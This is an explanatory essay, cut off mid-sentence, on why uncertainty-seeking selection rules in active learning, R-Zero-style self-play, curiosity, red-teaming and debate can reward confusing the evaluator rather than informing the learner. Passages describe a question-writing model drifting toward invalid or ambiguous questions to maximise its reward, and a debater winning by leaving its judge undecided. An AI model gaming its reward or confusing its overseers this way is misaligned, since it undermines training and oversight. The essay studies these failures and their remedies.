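# When uncertainty-seeking objectives reward confusing the evaluator

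## The parties, their roles and the kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty-seeking objectives are rules for training or overseeing AI systems that favour cases on which a model is unsure or several judges disagree. They have long been used in active learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm picks the examples that people will label. They now also guide exploration in reinforcement learning, the writing of training questions by language models, and the search for harmful outputs. The rationale is that an answer everyone could have predicted teaches nothing. But an unpredictable answer does not always teach something, because people and models are also unsure about coin tosses, badly worded questions and subjects they do not understand. A system rewarded for finding uncertainty can earn reward from these cases too.

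R-Zero, a method for training language models on mathematics without human data, is a clear case. Two copies of one model take turns: the challenger writes questions, and the solver attempts each one several times. There is no answer key, so the solver's most common answer is treated as correct (a pseudo-label). *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) gives the challenger's reward as $\min(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. If all ten attempts agree, the challenger gets 0. If five agree, it gets 0.5, the maximum. The solver then trains on questions for which $p$ is in the middle of the range. This works at first. *R-Zero* (2025) reports a gain of 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks for the small model Qwen3-4B-Base.

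In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew 200 of the challenger's questions from each of five rounds and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether each was a valid problem. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Sampling error at that size is three or four points, too small to explain the fall, though the judge is also a model and will have made some mistakes. Among the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's own filter and reached the solver, only 27.64% were valid. Of 1,317 invalid questions sorted by type, 28.9% contained a contradiction, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7% lacked necessary information. The solver answered them anyway, and the challenger's reward does not depend on whether a correct answer exists.

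The formula even favours ambiguous questions over other bad ones. If ten attempts give ten different answers, the challenger's reward is only 0.1, so complete gibberish scores poorly. A question with two natural readings gets the full 0.5 when half the attempts adopt each reading.

### Selector, evaluator and learner

The selector is the process that picks or generates cases and earns reward for uncertainty, disagreement or a judge's failure to decide. The evaluator is the person or model whose answer, score or prediction the reward depends on. The learner is whatever the exercise is meant to improve. Different parties fill these roles in different settings.

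| Setting | Selector | Evaluator | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labelling | The algorithm that picks pairs of responses to compare | A human or model labeller | The reward model |
| Curiosity-driven exploration | The agent's policy, which chooses where to go next | The agent's own predictive model | The same predictive model |
| Self-play on generated questions | The challenger | The solver | The solver, in its next phase of training |
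| Automated red-teaming | A model or search procedure that writes attack prompts | A harm classifier or a judge | The model under attack, once developers train on the finds |
| Debate | A debater | The judge | The debaters, who train on the verdicts |

In preference labelling, a labeller sees two responses from a language model, or two recorded movements of a robot, and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to assign each response a number, called its reward. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the labeller prefers response 1 with probability $e^{R_1}/(e^{R_1}+e^{R_2})$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred; if one is higher by 2, that response has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to fit the recorded choices, and developers then train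 the language model to produce responses with high rewards. Comparisons are easy to collect, but each provides little information. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that a comparison of two options yields at most one bit, which is the reason to choose comparisons carefully. The selector has to choose a comparison before it is labelled, so it usually relies on the reward model's prediction of the labeller's choice.

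In curiosity-driven exploration, an agent gets a bonus, on top of its ordinary reward, for reaching situations that its world model predicts badly. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model to find prompts that draw harmful output from it, and the automated version needs a classifier to identify harmful output. Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. A debater arguing for a false answer does better if the judge cannot decide than if the judge has found the error.

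In curiosity-driven learning and self-play, one model is both evaluator and learner. No outside party sees the cases, so nothing catches a bad case unless the designers build in a check.

### Kinds of uncertainty and how to measure them

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) divides the uncertainty of an agent that predicts its surroundings into the two standard kinds, epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. For example, a model that has seen three photographs of a rare bird is unsure about the fourth, and thirty more would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the answer or the world and remains however much data the agent has. A million recorded tosses of a fair coin do not help predict the next one. The stock example in curiosity research is a television that shows static. Hou and colleagues write the agent's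 next observation as a predictable part plus noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error is drawn to the noise once the noise is large.

A selector cannot observe either kind directly and has to use a score. Predictive entropy measures how unpredictable the next answer is, in bits, whatever the cause:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. A fair coin toss scores 1 bit. So does a true-or-false question about which the model knows nothing, although one look at an encyclopedia would settle it.

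Ensemble disagreement is the spread of predictions among several models of the same thing, and researchers use it as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If five models of the same room predict five different landing places for a ball, the spread is large, and it shrinks as the models are trained on more throws. The method is attractive because five well-trained models of a fair coin all predict 50%, so the spread is zero even though the entropy is still one bit.

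The attraction depends on comparing predicted probabilities, but some systems compare answers instead. Selvendran and Zhang kept R-Zero's uncertainty reward and added a second term, at half the weight, for disagreement among three solvers. Each solver makes ten attempts and submits its most common answer, and the score is the entropy of the three submissions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Three identical answers score 0, a two-to-one split about 0.58, and three different answers 1. If a question has two equally good answers and each solver's majority falls on one of them by chance, the solvers split two to one three times out of four. The question then scores about 0.43 on average, even though no solver has anything to learn from it. Two of the three solvers were the same model at different sampling temperatures and the third was a smaller Llama model, so some of the splits may only reflect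 the smaller model's mistakes.

### Why an evaluator is unsure or split

Four causes produce the same high score.

1. The answer is random. Nobody can say which side the next coin will land on, and asking again gives a new toss.
2. The question is ambiguous, or people truly differ. "What is on the shelf?" has several correct answers when the shelf holds several things. Bıyık describes a robot that must put away a banana: the fruit shelf is full, the shelf above it is for cooked meals, and the one below has plenty of room but holds toys. Sensible people will choose differently.
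3. The evaluator lacks the competence. A labeller who does not read Hungarian may still pick one of two Hungarian summaries, and a second labeller may pick the other.
4. The learner has something to learn. One summary of a report gets a date wrong, a labeller with the report at hand can see it, and the reward model has not yet met errors of that sort.

A case is informative, and so worth finding, only if the evaluator's answer can help close a gap in the learner's knowledge of what it is meant to learn. A confusing case scores high on uncertainty, but the evaluator's response gives the learner little or no usable information. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which concerns training a model to use tools on images, criticizes R-Zero's score for capturing "only how confused the solver is", which is a poor guide to whether a problem calls for a tool.

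The boundary depends on the learner's task. If a reward model has to represent one set of preferences, the banana question mostly adds noise. Bıyık instead aims to learn several reward functions at once, along with the share of people who hold each, so the disagreement is useful data. Real cases also mix causes of uncertainty. A hard medical question can be vague, beyond the labeller's expertise and instructive at the same time.

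### Choosing from a pool and generating new cases

Some selectors choose from a fixed pool of existing cases, and others make their own. A fixed pool limits the damage, because the selector can at worst pick the confusing cases already in it.

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods on questions about photographs, using five models and four datasets. The methods generally did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse. They tended to select groups of questions that the models could not learn, such as ones that required reading text in the image ("What is the first word on the black car?"), outside knowledge, or a guess at what an underspecified question meant. People can read the word on a car, so the labels for those questions were usable in principle, but the models were not competent enough to learn from them. When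 Karamcheti and colleagues removed such questions from the pool, the methods improved. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) reports the same failure, and the same improvement after removing such examples, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

A selector that generates its own cases can produce confusing ones that no pool contained. In 1992 Kevin Lang and Eric Baum applied an algorithm of Baum's to handwritten digits. Given one image of a 5 and one of a 7, the algorithm looks for the boundary by examining images on the line between them. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, recount that people had to label "a random-looking blur" halfway between the digits and gave very inconsistent answers. Their remedy was to let the labeller answer "I don't know". Bary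 (2015), in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, quotes the original report, which describes a slightly different procedure: people scanned through the images with a mouse and clicked on the one that seemed to lie at the edge of recognisability. The result was worse than that of three ordinary algorithms trained on sampled digits, and worse than a boundary drawn at right angles halfway between the two starting images, which uses no human answers. Bary disputes the common conclusion that generated queries are useless in practice, because this task was unnatural and others would suit people better. That seems fair, but in this experiment the search did lead straight to the images that people judge worst.

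The theoretical reason to accept this risk is that a learner may need far fewer labels if it can ask about any point. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, compares such a learner with one that can ask only about points it has sampled, where the task is to find a flat boundary between two classes. For some data distributions, the number of labels needed grows like $1/\varepsilon$ for the learner limited to sampled points and like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for the other, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error rate. Ignoring constants, at 1% error that is on the order of a hundred labels against fewer than ten. But the comparison assumes that every answer is correct, even for points arbitrarily close to the boundary, and Lang and Baum's volunteers could not give correct answers for such points.

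R-Zero both generates and selects questions, and the figures from Li and colleagues roughly separate the two effects. The invalid share of the challenger's questions rose from 23.5% in the first round to 60.5% in the fifth. The filter, which only chooses among questions already written, raised that share to 72.4%. The challenger's search for reward may not explain all of the first increase, because the solver was training on faulty pseudo-labels during those rounds and the two models affect each other's training.

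In the experiment by Selvendran and Zhang, the disagreement score rose from 0.61 to 0.72 over eight batches as the challenger trained. A solver trained on the resulting questions gained 1.34 points on competition mathematics over the R-Zero baseline, so many of the questions were useful, but the score alone can't show whether ambiguity caused part of the rise. Questions from *VisPlay*, a system that writes its own questions about images, became less answerable over time. In *From Blind Spots to Gains* (2026), three language models rated how answerable they were, and the average had fallen to 2.98 out of 5 by the third round. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), the challenger earns the most reward when the solver succeeds at an intermediate rate. The paper argues that a sufficiently intelligent challenger can reach that rate without teaching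 the solver anything useful. For example, if the answer to a question depends on a hidden coin toss, any solver will be right half the time, however long it trains.

### When the evaluator's failures are the target

Sometimes a search is meant to find cases that the evaluator gets wrong. A developer who tests a reward model before training a language model against it wants to find the responses it misjudges, because training would otherwise exploit them. Someone who audits a harm classifier wants to find the harmful texts that it passes. A response that would be useless for training a new reward model can then be valuable, provided that a more reliable judgement shows that the evaluator erred. The cause of the uncertainty still matters. If two reward models disagree about a joke because people would too, the disagreement does not reveal a defect in either model.

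## An uncertain answer and an informative answer

Whether a selector picks confusing cases depends a good deal on the score it uses. Most active learning relies on one of four rules. Uncertainty sampling, query by committee and volume removal all look at how evenly the predictions are split. Expected information gain also considers how sure the evaluator would be.

### Four rules for choosing a question

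Uncertainty sampling means asking about the case whose answer the current model predicts with the least confidence. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, from 1994, applies the rule to sorting documents. People label the documents about which the classifier is least certain, the classifier trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats. This resembles training on examples that the classifier gets wrong, except that nobody knows which those are before the documents are labeled. A prediction near 50% is a reasonable sign of a mistake, but a good classifier will also predict near 50% for a document that people cannot classify.

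Query by committee uses several models that all fit the labels collected so far. Each model predicts the answer to each candidate question, and the algorithm picks the question on which the predictions are most evenly split.

In volume removal, the learner keeps a weight on every hypothesis, such as each reward function the user might have. After an answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that answer, so the weights of hypotheses that predicted it badly shrink most. The volume removed is the total weight lost, and the learner asks the question with the largest expected volume removed. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used this method to learn how people want a car to drive. Its algorithm generated pairs of trajectories (recorded or simulated movements) for people to compare. It learned faster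 than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate them.

Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the quantity being learned. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) puts it into a form that is practical to compute, called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement).

### Subtracting the evaluator's own uncertainty

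Let $\theta$ be the hypothesis that the learner wants to identify, such as a user's preferences, and $y$ the answer to a question. The learner's uncertainty about $\theta$ is $H(\theta)$ before the answer and, on average, $\mathbb{E}_y[H(\theta \mid y)]$ after it. The expected information gain is the difference:

$$\text{gain} = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y[H(\theta \mid y)].$$

There are two ways to add up the total uncertainty about $\theta$ and $y$. One starts with the hypothesis and adds whatever would still be uncertain about the answer if the hypothesis were known. The other starts with the answer and adds whatever would still be uncertain about the hypothesis. Both give the same total:

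$$H(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y \mid \theta)] = H(y) + \mathbb{E}_y[H(\theta \mid y)].$$

Moving one term to each side gives

$$\text{gain} = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y \mid \theta)].$$

$H(y)$ is the predictive entropy, the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner knew $\theta$. When the evaluator is a person choosing between two options, this term is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the choice is even to someone who knows exactly what that person wants. Uncertainty sampling uses only $H(y)$.

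Houlsby and colleagues wanted this form mainly because it saves computation. The original formula requires the learner to update its beliefs once for each possible answer to each candidate question, or 2,000 times for 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The rearranged formula uses only the current beliefs.

Suppose a user wants either short replies or thorough ones, and the learner thinks the two are equally likely. Query A offers two replies of the same length with different greetings, and the user picks between them at random regardless of which length they prefer. Query B offers a short reply and a thorough one. A user who prefers short replies picks the short one 95% of the time, and a user who prefers thorough replies picks it 5% of the time.

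For both queries the learner predicts a 50% chance of each answer, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Under Query A, knowing the user's taste would not help to predict the choice. The user's own uncertainty is also 1 bit, and the gain is zero. Under Query B the user's own uncertainty is

$$-0.95 \log_2 0.95 - 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits},$$

so the gain is about 0.71 bits. The original formula gives the same result. After an answer to Query B, the learner is 95% sure of one hypothesis, and its uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to 0.29. After an answer to Query A, it is still at 50%.

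| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the first answer under each hypothesis | 50% and 50% | 95% and 5% |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Evaluator's own uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

Leaving out the evaluator's uncertainty does no harm when the evaluator is equally reliable on every question, because the uncertainty then doesn't affect the ranking. Houlsby and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing points to label, and their results fit this account. One artificial dataset had a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Choosing by entropy did badly there. Query by committee also did badly, because counting votes discards how confident each committee member is. On data without noise, entropy and information gain pick the same points. Entropy also matched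 information gain on many of the real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues take as a sign that those datasets contain little noise.

Across all the classification experiments, every other method needed more labels on average than BALD to reach 97.5% of the performance possible with the whole pool labeled. The closest competitor, which had the advantage of seeing the test points, needed a median of only 1.4 extra labels. So uncertainty sampling may look fine on a clean benchmark and still fail on a pool whose questions vary in quality.

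### Volume removal and identical options

Volume removal gives Query A and Query B the same score, even though its definition, unlike that of entropy, refers to the hypotheses themselves. It counts the weight an answer removes, before the learner rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. In the example, each hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.5. Any answer to Query A reduces both weights to 0.25, so the hypotheses remain equally likely. An answer to Query B leaves weights of 0.475 and 0.025, which makes one hypothesis 19 times as likely as the other. Both queries remove half the total weight.

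Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved a general version. If a query offers $K$ options and the learner expects the user to pick option $k$ with probability $m_k$, the expected volume removed is

$$1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k^2.$$

The sum of squares is smallest when every $m_k$ equals $1/K$, so the score cannot exceed $1 - 1/K$. A query that shows $K$ copies of the same trajectory reaches this maximum, even though the answer carries no information. (The printed proof puts the square inside the average over hypotheses, while the formula the algorithm optimizes has it outside. The bound holds either way.) Bıyık and colleagues also give an example much like Queries A and B, except that the user's choice in the good query is almost certain. Both queries are global maxima of volume removal.

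With two options the score is $2m(1-m)$, which, like entropy, is highest at $m = 0.5$ and falls symmetrically on both sides. Volume removal and uncertainty sampling therefore rank questions identically for ordinary comparisons of two responses. R-Zero's reward, $\min(p, 1-p)$, also gives this ranking when the solver's attempts produce only two different answers.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that this is because the search for a query usually gets stuck at a local maximum, which may be a sensible question, and misses the global maximum, which is a useless one. If they are right, a better search algorithm would make the questions worse.

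A question can be useless even when its options differ. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot that has to learn how fast a user wants it to move, where any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal leads the robot to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because a correct answer would rule out half the range, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart.

Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the user's ideal speed, and the user chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule. The rewards for speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second differ by at most 0.2, so the user picks the better one at most 55% of the time, and the answer gives about 0.007 bits of information. A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 gives about 0.74 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. Volume removal gives both questions the same score, 0.5.

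### Tests with simulated and real users

Under information gain, identical options get the lowest possible score, zero. Computing the gain takes about as much work as computing the volume removed. Both rules choose one question at a time without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues show that with information gain and a finite set of candidate questions, a learner choosing this way can still gather 95% of the information of an ideal sequence if it asks roughly three times as many questions.

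They compared the rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract dynamical system, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from an obstacle, and the learner had to find the weights. For each task they drew 100 random sets of weights to serve as simulated users, and the selector picked each question from 500,000 randomly generated ones. They measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. The learner improved faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to the questions chosen by information gain, especially early on. Information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection, which means that volume removal chose harder questions than random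 selection did.

These simulations are close to a best case for information gain, because the simulated users chose by the same formula the learner used to estimate their uncertainty.

Bıyık and colleagues also tried adding a third answer, "About Equal". This helped volume removal, since a pair of identical options no longer gets the top score, but information gain still learned faster. Volume removal also still ranks a useless question above one that would reveal which option the user prefers. By the paper's formula and settings, a user who sees two identical movements answers "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each movement 27% of the time. That question gets a volume-removal score of 0.64, close to the new maximum of 0.67. A question on which every user has a strong preference, and the learner thinks either direction equally likely, scores only 0.5.

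The user study was small, with 15 people for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Participants answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. After each one, they rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks ($p < 0.005$). Volume removal also produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart, while information gain largely avoided such pairs. This difference was significant for driving ($p < 0.05$) and tossing ($p < 0.005$).

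At the end of those two tasks, participants saw one movement optimized for each of the two learned reward functions. They preferred the movement for the reward function learned with information gain ($p < 0.05$). This result matters most for a learner, because easy questions would be of little use if the learner learned less from them. The robot task did not include this comparison because computing the best movements would have taken too long.

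Information gain can also be used to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as for the user's time, and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. They prove that this rule is optimal under their objective. The gain can never exceed the learner's remaining uncertainty, so it shrinks as the learner approaches the answer. The rule would not work with volume removal, because a pair of identical options scores 0.5 however much the learner already knows.

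This depends on the estimate of the user's own uncertainty, which comes from an assumed model of how people choose. Bıyık and colleagues say their method is limited mainly by the accuracy of that model.

### Information about the wrong quantity

A question with a high information gain can still be a poor choice, because the gain depends on what $\theta$ stands for. In BALD it usually stands for all the parameters of a model. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that BALD ignores the inputs the model will meet in use, and so tends to favour data of limited relevance. For instance, the images that give the most information about the parameters of a street-photograph classifier might be odd ones that no street camera will ever take. Their alternative, expected predictive information gain, measures the information gained about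 the model's predictions. Houlsby and colleagues had already suggested a step in this direction, which was to score a question only for what it reveals about the parameters of interest.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives the exact correction. An observation's value for predicting a target is the information it gives about the hidden factor, minus the information it would still give about that factor if the target were already known. If the target does not depend on the hidden factor, the two terms are equal, and the observation does not help predict the target, however much it reveals about the factor.

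Young also constructs a case in which the whole pool consists of questions like Query A. A hidden coin toss fixes the answer to one question outside the pool, and the answers to all questions inside it are unrelated coin tosses. The learner has one bit of uncertainty about the outside question, and the standard measure counts all of it as epistemic, since anyone who knew the hidden toss would have none. Yet no number of labels from the pool reduces this uncertainty, while a single label from outside removes it. The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data can reduce, therefore has to specify which data. A selector that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more labels from the same pool would waste its whole budget here. If it computed the gain of each available question, every result would be zero.

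BatchBALD extends BALD to choosing many questions at once. It scores the whole batch together so that the batch doesn't contain ten versions of the same question. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) reports that BatchBALD can mix up epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and choose worse batches as a result. The paper proposes a replacement that uses the predicted probabilities instead of the answers.

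### Ensembles as a substitute for the hypotheses

Computing the gain exactly requires a probability for every hypothesis, which is out of reach for a large neural network. The usual substitute is an ensemble. If model $m$ of $M$ gives the predicted probabilities $q_m$, the estimate is

$$\hat{I} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(q_m).$$

This is the same subtraction as before, with models in place of hypotheses. Two models that predict 95% and 5% give 0.71 bits, and two that both predict 50% give zero. The estimate is right if the models fairly sample the hypotheses that the data leave open. In that case, they disagree because data are lacking, and the right new data would bring them into agreement. Real ensembles also agree or disagree for other reasons.

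Sampling noise is the easiest of these to see. If each model gives a single answer, as in the disagreement score of Selvendran and Zhang, every $H(q_m)$ is zero, so the score subtracts nothing. With a large committee, Query A then scores 1 bit, the same as Query B. Any method that samples one language model repeatedly and counts the different replies has the same weakness.

Estimating each model's probabilities from repeated samples helps but leaves some error. If five copies of one model each answer a coin-toss question ten times, their answer rates will differ by luck, and the formula will give an average gain of about 0.06 bits even though the true gain is zero. A selector that searches thousands of such questions will find the ones where luck made the figure much larger.

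Differences in initialization are harder to judge. The networks in a deep ensemble, the most common kind of ensemble, usually train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of that data. Young shows that the resulting disagreement can be far too low or far too high.

The low case uses a noisy version of the hidden coin. The coin decides whether the answer to a question is "yes" 90% or 10% of the time, and the networks' training data don't indicate which, so every well-trained network learns to make the best available prediction, 50%. In ensembles of eight small networks, the measured disagreement fell during training from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), while the true value stayed at 0.3681. Disagreement near zero can therefore mean that there is nothing to learn, as with a fair coin, or that all the models make the same uncertain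 prediction about something that one or two labels would largely settle.

In the high case, linear models have more weights than data points (60 against 20 in the experiment). Each model fits the data perfectly but keeps its random starting values in the directions that the data don't constrain. Doubling the spread of those starting values quadruples the variance of the predictions, even though the data are the same. The formula matched the simulated ensembles with a median error of 1.9%. In this example, the variance is wrong by the same factor for every question, so the ranking of questions is still correct. A selector that takes the top question would therefore do well, but one that compares the score with a cost, or adds it to another reward, would not.

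Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, conclude that deep ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty. They retrained networks on randomly reweighted versions of the training data, using several random seeds for each version, and divided the disagreement among the networks into a part due to the data and a part due to the seeds. On average, the data part was 11% as large as the seed part for the small images of CIFAR-10, 30% for ImageNet, 37% for news articles and 66% for a skin-lesion dataset with only 900 training images. Ordinary deep ensembles tracked the seed part closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. They also prove that the sum of the two parts approaches the true information gain as data accumulate. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters is exactly right and that the data can identify it, which they acknowledge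 is doubtful for neural networks.

The dominance of the seed part is a mixed result for a selector. Jain and Bates suggest that adding networks to the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would, and disagreement that averaging can remove is a weak reason to request a label. But seeds also matter most where the data don't determine the answer, as in Young's linear models, and a label does help there. The useful test is whether a label would make the networks agree, which can't be determined from the size of their disagreement.

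Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, are more critical. They tested an ensemble of ten networks on a curve with a wiggly, almost noiseless stretch on the left and a smooth, noisy stretch on the right. The networks all smoothed over the wiggles in the same way, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty on the left was low and their errors there were counted as noise in the data. A selector using this ensemble would avoid the left side as random, although the model had most to learn there. They then trained 200 networks, ten on each of 20 fresh datasets, and found that the original ensemble understated how much predictions vary. They advise treating such estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. That is sensible for their experiment, but in Young's linear models disagreement can also exceed the true value.

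Disagreement may also depend on the size of the models. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that it collapses when each ensemble member is an average of several networks, since averaging cancels most of the differences. The paper hypothesizes that very wide networks do something similar by averaging over many units. If so, a disagreement threshold for requesting labels that works for a small model would be too high for a large one, even when both have the same amount to learn.

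## When the assumed model of the evaluator is wrong

Information gain is zero for a coin-toss question only if the answer is also a coin toss in the selector's assumed model of the evaluator.

Suppose a learner wants to know whether a user cares more about speed or safety in computer programs, and thinks the two equally likely. Query C offers two long programs, one written for speed and one for safety. The selector assumes that the user will pick the program that fits their preference 95% of the time. In fact, the user can't read code and picks at random.

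The selector computes a gain of about 0.71 bits, the same as for Query B. The true gain is zero, because the user is equally likely to pick either program whichever preference they hold. But the answer still raises the learner's belief in one of the hypotheses, at random, from 50% to 95%.

Asking this question leaves the learner worse off, on average, than not asking it. A standard score for a belief is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Before the answer, that score is −1 bit. Afterwards it is −0.07 bits if the guess was right and −4.32 bits if it was wrong, or −2.20 on average. The selector's expected gain was 0.71 bits, but the learner's score fell by an average of 1.20 bits.

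Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't reliably repair the damage. After the first answer, the computed gain of a second such question falls to 0.17 bits because the learner is already confident. Under the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues, the session ends if the question's cost exceeds this gain, and half the time the learner is left 95% sure of the wrong hypothesis. If the learner asks ten such questions, the evaluator's guesses split five to five only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, one hypothesis gets at least two more answers than the other, and the learner ends up more than 99.7% sure of a hypothesis that is wrong half the time.

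### Why a maximising selector finds these questions

Overestimating the evaluator's reliability on a question raises that question's score. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 comparisons about the same preference. The evaluator answers 990 of them with 80% reliability, the selector knows this, and each has an initial gain of 0.28 bits. The other ten are like Query C. Random selection picks one of the ten 1% of the time, but a selector that maximises the computed gain asks all ten first.

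The Bradley-Terry rule makes such mistakes likely. It predicts a reliable choice whenever one option has a much higher reward than the other, but a large difference in reward may be hard to see. One wrong step on page 30 can make a proof worthless, and a labeller who skims it alongside a correct proof will miss the error. Comparing several reward models does not help if they all rest on the assumption that labellers notice such errors.

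Including some uncertainty about the evaluator in the model helps a great deal. If the selector assigns a 50% chance to the user guessing on Query C, the average reliability drops to 72.5% and the computed gain to 0.15 bits, so the selector ranks the 80% questions first.

Overestimating irreducible uncertainty is also a mistake. In *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, first on 10 examples and then on 10,000. With three of the four standard methods they tried, much of the uncertainty classed as irreducible after 10 examples had disappeared after 10,000. A selector that used the first estimates would subtract too much uncertainty as irreducible and pass over images the network could learn from.

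### Experimental design under misspecification

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produces the data. Most research on misspecification concerns physical measurements, but the problem applies equally to a labeller's answers. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that active learning uses its model both to choose the data and to learn from them, so an error in the model harms both steps.

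In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a curve. A learner that knows the curve's general shape can fit it from points at one end, but a learner that wrongly assumes a straight line will find one that fits that end and fails elsewhere. In their simulations, selective sampling did more harm as misspecification increased, and less when the learner assumed noisier answers. Both results also held in a simulated preference-learning experiment. They note that for linear models with a fixed noise level, the best sequence of questions does not depend on the answers. Even a strange answer would therefore not change what the selector asks next.

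Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the problem as a game. The experimenter picks a design, and an opponent called nature changes the process that produces the answers so as to make the design as uninformative as possible. If nature could do anything, it would make the answers independent of the quantity being learned, like the guesses in Query C, and every design would be worthless. The method therefore limits how far nature may depart from the assumed model. The resulting rule for updating beliefs is

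$$\text{new belief} \propto \text{old belief} \times (\text{likelihood of the answer})^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means less trust in the model. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one answer to Query C moves the belief to 81% instead of 95%.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on two problems in which the real data were noisier than the model assumed. In one, the experimenter divided test subjects between two versions of a product. The ordinary method ($\alpha = 1$) gave an average error of 0.106, hardly better than the 0.109 from a random division, while the robust version with $\alpha = 0.115$ and its own best division gave 0.071. In the other problem, fitting a line, the ordinary method cut the error from 0.682 to 0.257, and the robust version only improved this to 0.247. So the ordinary method can still choose useful questions when its noise model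 is wrong. The experimenter also has to fix $\alpha$ before seeing any data, and a very cautious value can make the results worse.

Applying the same discount to every question also can't identify the bad ones. With two equally likely hypotheses, the robust gain of a question like Query C still rises with its assumed reliability for any $\alpha$. The selector would therefore still ask Query C before the 80% questions, though it would draw a weaker conclusion from the answer.

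*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) instead gives less weight to measurements that fall far from the predicted value. In one demonstration, the task was to locate two hidden objects from the strength of their signals. When some readings were corrupted, standard design failed to locate both objects, but the robust version succeeded. This works for outliers, but a guess between two options doesn't produce an outlier, because either answer looks normal.

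Another approach is to look for questions whose answers would show that the assumed model is wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes one score for how well an experiment discriminates between rival models and another for the information gained or lost relative to the true model. With a human evaluator, an experiment that discriminates between models could be a comparison whose correct answer the developers already know.

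### The bias from choosing what to label

Selective sampling causes a statistical problem even if every label is correct. A learner usually trains by minimising its average error on the labelled examples, on the assumption that they represent the whole population. Examples picked for being unusual do not. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, corrected this with weights. If the selector picks the $m$-th of $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ examples, and the chosen example had probability $q_m$ of being picked at that step, its weight is

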